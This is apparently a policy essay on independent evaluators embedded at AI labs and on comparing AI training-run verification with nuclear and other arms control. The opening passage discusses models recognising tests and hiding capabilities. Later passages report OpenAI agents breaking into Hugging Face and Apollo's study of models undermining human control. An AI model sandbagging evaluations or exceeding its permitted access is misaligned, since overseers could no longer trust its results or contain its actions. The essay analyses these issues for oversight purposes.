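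Deeper access would help with all of these problems. Evaluators who can read the model's raw reasoning may find passages that identify the task as a test. Evaluators who have snapshots from different stages of training can look for an ability that appears and then vanishes. If they are allowed to train the model further on correct solutions, a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the skill. They could also compare the test results with the company's own use of the model. For example, if the company's staff rely on the model to write attack code, a report that it is bad at hacking would be hard to believe.

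### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before selling it. During that time, customers and rival researchers can't test the model, and it may be helping to build its successor. By the time an outside evaluation comes out with the public release, the company could already have replaced the model.

Some evaluators now have access to internal-only models, but they can't always report what they find. In November, OpenAI agreed to give Transluce access to at least one such model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that the agreement prevents it from publishing results on internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press OpenAI to act, but a rival deciding whether to slow down won't see them.

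Governments can also test models before release if they get early access. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such access to American models, which the Trump administration blocked for a while. It lifted the block about a month after the White House Accord, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The same report describes an open letter from scientists in 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that calls for a new institution to set industry-wide safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign because he thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering mistakes.

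### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The Accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so the terms are open to negotiation.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations tried to set those terms in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says no AI company should own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to what they find. Evaluators should also have funding that would continue after an unfavorable report, protection from retaliatory lawsuits and the same access as the company's highly privileged employees. The signatories want companies to bring in several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree.

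Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts much of the principle, stating that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides workspace. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is less clearly independent. It studies how models work internally, and its assessment is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

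Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve member organizations grew with funding from the effective altruism movement, and that the same people often appear across them. For example, a METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, a standards group, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a reason to bring in evaluators from other backgrounds, but they don't obviously make anyone lenient, since a donor worried about catastrophic AI has little to gain from a flattering report.

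Dependence on access seems the greater danger. A company can decline to renew an evaluator's access after embarrassing findings, and the possibility of withholding it gives the company leverage even if nobody states the threat. Working in the company's building adds social pressure. Chiodo describes auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays and then find it difficult to criticize people who have almost become friends. But he also says that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Moving auditors out of the building would reduce that access, so rotating them might work better.

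### The fight over what evaluators may publish

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication in negotiations. As late as 5 October they wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

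The companies said they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets or that evaluators could carry those secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

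Anthropic replied that the account didn't fairly describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

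These replies leave the companies some control over what evaluators publish. A new firm whose report needs Anthropic's approval doesn't have editorial independence, and OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out removing passages. Much depends on who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and a person who knew of past dealings said that companies' secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a strong result might rest on an unreleased training method. If the company redacts the method, readers see the conclusion but have to trust the evaluator about the evidence for it.

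METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, went to OpenAI to find out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to stay two days but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. After hearing OpenAI's comments, the researchers also adjusted the report's structure, emphasis and tone. By their account, it otherwise kept everything that mattered to its conclusions.

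The researchers defended what they had found and spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end. But they also said that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with one risk in mind, that developers might become less willing to invite outsiders in after serious incidents. Such a concern can soften a report without the company asking for anything.

Lack of time also affected the quality of the work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

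### How embedded evaluation works so far

In principle, embedded evaluators get company laptops, desks and accounts, and choose what to investigate as they learn more. They then publish conclusions about evidence that the company can't release, such as compute and training details.

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. The highest tier, which METR has, gives similar publication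 rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic couldn't veto METR's findings, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as Freedom Bunker reported. The right to dispute redactions is still worth having, because a reader who knows that evidence is missing and that the evaluator objected can at least ask why.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with Anthropic's, as the companies and evaluators have described them.

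| Evaluator and host | Subject | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | A single chapter | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only | Redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
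| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | Records and snapshots from that run | Redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not spelled out | Redactions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. The same story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved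 list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who believed a test had been rigged would probably look for another way to report it.

OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell assessors. Korbak now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly.

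OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The assessments' narrow scope is a bigger problem than the missing messages. thezvi points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nor is any of them a general survey of what its best model can do. A government that wanted to know whether OpenAI had crossed a capability threshold would get only a partial answer from them.

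Some of the terms are well designed, though. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused and how that affected its conclusions. Under both provisions, readers learn that a particular piece of information exists and that OpenAI chose to withhold it, which is what they need to know to infer something from its silence.

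*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but an agreement should set a deadline. Otherwise, a company could hold back a finding until the model was obsolete by claiming it was still working on a fix.

Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December and last six weeks, so its fieldwork should end in mid-January. Apollo's will take four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't finalized the details.

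## Training runs compared with nuclear tests, enrichment plants and other strategic activities

A government can't post evaluators in a rival's laboratories without the rival's consent, so it often has to rely on what it can observe from outside. Some strategic activities are much easier to observe than others, and five questions bring out the differences:

1. Does the activity leave a physical sign?
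2. Does the sign reveal what the activity is for?
3. How much time passes between detection and the consequence that matters?
4. Can the party split the activity up or move it?
5. Can outsiders reconstruct it afterward?

### Nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that seismometers can record thousands of kilometers away. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force, but its organization already runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and stations that sample the air for radioactive gas and particles.

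For tests in hard rock, seismologists use formulas close to

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

though the constants depend on the local geology. North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, which works out at about a third of a kiloton. Its test on 3 September 2017 had a magnitude of 6.1, or roughly 160 kilotons. In most of the world the network can detect explosions of magnitude 3.5 to 4, which by the same formula means 50 to 250 tons of TNT.

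A state could try to muffle a nuclear test by holding it in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, that would lower the magnitude of a one-kiloton test from about 4.5 to 2.6. So very small tests may escape detection, but a test of a full-sized bomb would not.

Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of seismic waves, and radioactive gas confirms that the explosion was nuclear. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon. Nobody has to determine a test's purpose, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also bans peaceful nuclear explosions.

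### Missiles and submarines

The first US-Soviet agreement limiting strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on national technical means, meaning each state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's. This worked because silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centers that looked nothing like the isolated ranges where missiles sat in silos.

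In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found more than 200 silos under construction in the deserts of western China, but the images couldn't show how many would ever hold a missile. Submarines are easy to count in a shipyard or in port but very hard to find at sea, which is why navies put missiles on them.

### Natanz and Fordow

Uranium enrichment is harder to observe. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group thought it was a fuel production plant. Private analysts publicly identified it as a probable enrichment plant only in December, using satellite images. Inspectors first visited in February 2003.

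Iran built the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, French and British leaders revealed it publicly, saying that their intelligence services had followed it for years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year, so its size was evidence that it was meant for weapons. Iran didn't start enriching there until around the end of 2011, which left governments more than two years to respond.

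Inspectors did not discover either site themselves. Once admitted, though, they could learn a lot about past activity there by wiping surfaces and analyzing the dust. In January 2023 they found uranium particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the 60 percent Iran had declared.

### Biological weapons and cyber operations

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. The convention has no inspections. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a violation but couldn't prove one.

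Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Local doctors who had kept tissue samples helped outsiders reconstruct the accident, but by then the program had operated for nearly two decades while the treaty was in force.

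Cyber operations are even harder to observe from outside. In the spring of 2020, Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into updates of network software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed the updates. The operation came to light only in December, after a security firm investigated a breach of its own network. Investigators could then reconstruct much of the operation from the code and the victims' logs. They could not tell from the code alone whether the intruders wanted to spy or to do damage, since both begin with the same access.

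### Where a training run fits

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days needs about 45 MW, as worked out earlier, so the building that houses it is much easier to find than a biological laboratory. It is probably easier to find than a centrifuge plant too, because centrifuges use little electricity. But a satellite image of the building won't show when a run starts or ends, or whether the chips are training a model.

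| Activity | Physical sign | Shows the purpose? | Time from detection to consequence | Can it be split or moved? | Can outsiders reconstruct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | Strong above about 250 tons | Yes | Months or years, until a usable weapon exists | No | Yes, from seismic records |
| Missile silo | Strong | Yes | Years during construction, half an hour after launch | No, though it may be empty | Yes, from old images |
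| Missile submarine | Strong in port, weak at sea | Yes | The same, or less after launch | It moves constantly | Its construction, but seldom its patrols |
| Enrichment plant | Moderate | Partly, from its size and layout | Weeks to years, depending on uranium stocks | Yes, into smaller plants | Largely, from dust and material accounts |
| Biological weapons program | Weak | No | Possibly none | Yes, easily | Sometimes, from samples and witnesses |
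| Cyber operation | None outside the network | No | Often none | Yes | Often, but months later |
| Large AI training run | Strong for the site, weak for the run | No | A year or more from construction, possibly days from the end of training | Yes, at some cost | Only with the developer's records |

Bombing a data center after a training run would destroy the chips, but copies of the model could survive elsewhere. By contrast, bombing Iran's Fordow enrichment plant before it opened would have set back the country's enrichment. Inspectors can also swab an enrichment plant for uranium dust, but a training run leaves no comparable residue on the hardware to show what was computed.

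### Existence, scale, purpose, progress and outcome

An outsider who finds a large data center knows that a training run is possible there, but usually can't establish that any particular run exists unless the developer announces it. An outsider can more easily put an upper limit on a run's scale. If a site draws 45 MW and its chips are about as efficient as H100s, it can't perform much more than 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

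The purpose of a training run is nearly invisible from outside, and only insiders, spies and people with access to the logs can see its progress. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can learn something about the outcome, though its capabilities are difficult to elicit. If the company keeps the model internal, outsiders may have no evidence of the outcome.

Nuclear tests are almost the reverse, because outsiders observe the result directly. In 2006, North Korea reportedly told China to expect a yield of about four kilotons. Seismic readings indicated less than a tenth of that, so foreign governments knew almost immediately that the test had mostly failed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control in general relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method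 exists for harmful behavior in an AI system.

### Dual-use technology and the dead zone

States have limited many weapons, even though nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe explain which ones by two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what it looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. The second is its integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use it.

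States need intrusive inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. Inspecting a technology that is integrated into much of a state's military or economy also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Either problem alone is manageable. Nuclear enrichment looks much the same for fuel and for bombs, but the industry is small and isolated, so states could let inspectors in. Warships are part of nearly all naval planning, but their guns and armor distinguish them from merchant ships, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors.

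Vaynman and Volpe say technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, while inspections could expose sensitive information. In a data set of 24 military technologies, they find that states failed to reach agreements on almost all those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

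They expect AI to end up there as well, because military systems will look like civilian ones from the outside and governments will refuse to open up algorithms they also use elsewhere. They suggest regulating behavior instead, since states can observe the effects of an action even when they can't observe a capability, though only after the damage is done.

Two years later they proposed a different solution in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that made military systems recognizable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. This might work for a drone, but it would be less useful for a training run because a developer can adapt a general model for military use after training it.

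Their verdict on AI as a whole seems right, but large-scale training is a narrower target. AI software is in phones and hospitals, while only a few companies can train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Large training runs are therefore closer to nuclear plants than to drones in their degree of integration. The comparison is imperfect because the same data centers also serve customers, including armies, and hold some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world.

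Inspectors need to tell military from civilian training only if the agreement treats them differently. A limit on all training runs above a certain size would remove that need, just as the nuclear test ban does by covering peaceful explosions. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, and the parties would give up the civilian benefits of larger runs. This would be a major loss for AI developers and their customers, whereas few people missed peaceful nuclear explosions.

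### Could rivals see enough to deter each other?

The most ambitious claim about the visibility of AI development comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Its threat is prevention rather than retaliation, which makes it depend heavily on what each side can observe:

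1. Building superintelligence requires training and research on a scale that needs large sites.
2. Rivals can see those sites.
3. Rivals can judge what the developer is building there.
4. Rivals can act before it is finished.
5. Therefore a state that bids for dominance should expect sabotage, and has reason not to try.

The first premise is currently strong. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that distributed training or concealed data centers could change this.

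In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold adds that new algorithms may matter as much as chips. His example is R1, a cheap and capable model whose release by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips to train the base model. At about 1.4 kW each, they would have drawn about 3 MW, well under the 10 MW at which satellite searches become reliable. But DeepSeek was catching up with an existing American model, and developing a new capability first may still require a much larger site.

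The second premise holds better for some observers than for others. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several with multiple sites, and thinks China can observe its rival more easily because these laboratories' security is so poor. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, though the models they publish openly partly make up for this. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat lax security as one reason sabotage and espionage are feasible. If so, better security would weaken the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

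For a foreign government, judging what a developer is building is much harder than finding its data center. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they often improve a model considerably after its initial training.

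Hendrycks has replied that states could watch for one activity, which he calls an intelligence recursion, where thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. He thinks it would take months and that rivals could recognize it. But companies approach this point gradually. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which puts the company partway there, and it is hard to say which further step should provoke an attack.

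Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line needn't be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't help much with seeing whether someone has crossed the line, because an automated research program, unlike a national blackout, would not be obvious to everyone.

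They also expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to accept inspections, which would make the red lines easier to monitor. MIRI calls this circular because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but could get them only by first making a credible threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would make the confrontation more dangerous.

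The dispute over whether a government would have time to react is mostly about how fast a recursion would go. Arnold cites scenarios lasting minutes, hours or days, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. A government could react in that time if it noticed the recursion near the beginning. Even if a recursion went faster, Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections could still support an earlier red line.

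Even timely sabotage might achieve less than the argument requires. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst joined, sabotage repeatedly slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway, but argue that sabotage would still slow them down and force them to spend money on defenses.

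A simple calculation shows how poor visibility and enormous stakes interact. Suppose p is the chance that a suspicious project really is a bid for dominance, s the chance that an attack would stop it, D the harm if the bid succeeded and A the cost of attacking, including retaliation. A government that weighs only these will attack if

p × s × D > A

If D is 100, A is 2 and s is one half, it attacks whenever p exceeds 4 percent. When p is just over 4 percent, about 24 of every 25 attacks would hit a project that wasn't a bid for dominance. Better intelligence would push most values of p toward 0 or 1 and prevent many of these mistakes.

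Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their framework. They are probably right, and making each side's projects easier to observe would help in either case. But they are defending MAIM as better than the alternatives, which doesn't prove the third premise. Leaders' beliefs may also matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, so a state might attack because it fears a capability its rival doesn't have.

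MIRI would move the red line back to chip factories and the concentration of compute in data centers, which outsiders can monitor. This fits the evidence better, since outsiders can most reliably learn whether a facility exists and how large it is, but it would mean giving up or delaying much of what advanced AI could offer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make itself more resilient. If the country expected to survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less need to detect it in advance.

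### What nuclear verification can teach

Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification layers, compared nuclear and AI verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He found it plausible that inspectors in both fields have to deal with governments and companies, protect sensitive information, outwit well-funded cheats and account for dual-use items across a whole country. The biggest difference he saw was political: states gave AI security a low priority and would accept less expense and intrusion for it. He added that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

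Baker thought verification for AI that needs thousands of specialized chips could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if governments prepared early. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. An early start matters, as the permanent gaps in the record of Iran's centrifuges show.

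### Measures that need no verification

States can also reduce the danger of a misunderstanding without letting anyone check what they are doing, through voluntary confidence-building measures such as hotlines and advance notices. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the AI dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing are such measures, because they restrain neither side and have no means of enforcement.

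The precedents go back to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to reduce the risk of naval crises. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centers for exchanging warnings, and in 2013 they extended the centers' role to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

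States can easily abandon these arrangements, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement of this kind. But a break from an established routine can still give other states early warning. War on the Rocks also describes a recent incident in which a false intelligence report, generated by AI during the American operation against Iran, nearly started a war between the United States and China. A communication channel between the two governments can help with a mistake like that even if neither trusts the other's account of its own models.

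The closest parallel for training runs would be the notices that the United States and Russia send before launching ballistic missiles. A government could announce that a run above some size would start at a named site in a given month, and say roughly what the model was for. Its rival couldn't verify the purpose, but would have one fewer unexplained data center to interpret. The rival could also compare the announced size with the power the site appears to draw, which might reveal a run ten times larger than announced.

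## What disclosure costs the party that discloses

A government that announces a large training run at a named site tells its rival which site to target. A company that opens its job logs to prove it is keeping a promise may show a competitor which experiments are working. So a party that has kept all its commitments can still have good reason to refuse to report.

### Why inspections can make an agreement impossible

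Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. States spend enormous sums on weapons even though an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman argue that the looking is what does the harm:

1. An agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race, so both could gain from one.
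2. A state that could secretly arm will comply only if the chance of detection is high enough.
3. The other side's satellites and spies can't make detection that likely, so the state has to admit inspectors or hand over information.
4. The same access reveals other things, such as how to attack a base or how weak the army is.
5. If the monitoring side learns too much, it does better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.
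6. Therefore an agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that it invites exploitation. If the minimum is above the maximum, there is no deal.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose B would gain 60 from cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. B complies only if the chance of detection, p, is at least 60 percent. Keeping the agreement is worth 25 to A, but inspections that detect cheating with probability p would also give A an advantage worth 50p if it broke the agreement. A therefore complies only if p is 50 percent or less, so no level of inspection makes both sides comply. If an inspection method that revealed less reduced A's advantage to 30p, both would comply at any p between 60 and 83 percent.

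Coe and Vaynman show that without the fourth premise, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is, because inspectors can search more thoroughly. This assumes that inspections cost little and that thorough ones would catch any violation. The second assumption is doubtful for AI capabilities, since even an evaluator with complete access can't prove that a model lacks an ability.

Iraq shows how disclosure can endanger the party that discloses. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programs and also protected his life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.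 American officials didn't realize how dangerous disclosure would be for Saddam and took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003.

Disclosure can also expose weakness. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty considered this shortage acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know about it. France relied on a British guarantee against Germany, and inspections would have revealed how little that guarantee was worth. An AI developer that is further behind than its investors or allies believe has a similar reason to keep auditors out.

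### Weights, training methods and locations

How much an AI developer risks depends on what the inspector needs to see. A model's weights, or parameters, are the most dangerous thing to expose, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that an evaluation can require a developer to hand its model to an outside auditor. Without that access, nobody can be confident that the model tested is the one in use. Counting chips or metering electricity doesn't require access to the weights, so it creates much less conflict between transparency and security.

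Training methods are harder to protect from an inspector, who can remember an idea after leaving the building. Larsen and Dean's job log includes code and datasets, and a rival could tell which projects the company thinks are promising just from a list of them by size. But methods lose their value over time. If competitors would have found a technique within four months anyway, publishing it after six gives away little. An auditor checking current compliance can't wait that long, so it makes sense to let the auditor read the log immediately and everyone else read a summary later.

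Satellites can find most data centers above 10 MW, so disclosing the location of a large one gives little away. An inspector inside would learn more that could help a saboteur, such as where the power comes in and how the cooling works. Small sites rely on their locations staying secret for protection. If states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, as Hendrycks and his coauthors propose, declaring a small site becomes riskier. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be more dangerous at sites that hold other secrets. A state could therefore make a training site easier to open to inspectors by moving its military work elsewhere.

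### Would knowing a rival's position calm a race?

A report can be harmful even if nobody attacks or steals anything, because it may change how hard rivals compete. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team chooses how careful to be:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
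2. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins for certain.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
5. No team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

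A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. These are equal when

s = Δ / e

so the leader can be this careful, up to full safety, without tempting the laggard to overtake it. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

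If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is x / (1 + e), again up to 1. Weak teams then take the most risks. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
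| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But AI developers know a good deal about their own models, so the last two columns matter more. Publishing everyone's capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, though it makes the race safer when enmity is moderate and skill matters little. The abstract's claim that danger rises the more teams know is therefore too strong.

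Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the assumption that the highest score always wins. They have two states, and the chance that state i beats state j is

exp(m kᵢ) / (exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ))

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

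Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, where each party knows only its own capability, and that public knowledge can be the riskiest case when a lead is very decisive and enmity is high. But they find that public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once luck matters enough. In their example, with enmity at 0.9, this happens when m falls below 6. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities cut the most corners in a decisive race, but they also have the most reason to become careful again once a small lead no longer guarantees victory.

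The model's historical examples fit it unevenly. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was ahead and launched its own satellite within four months. That fits the prediction that open competition between close rivals speeds a race. The missile example is less convincing. In the late 1950s American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build their own. By 1961 they had learned that this was wrong, and the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Yet the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so accurate information didn't stop the buildup.

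A wide gap doesn't always make a race safer, either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in this line of work, a wider gap is more dangerous when enmity is high.

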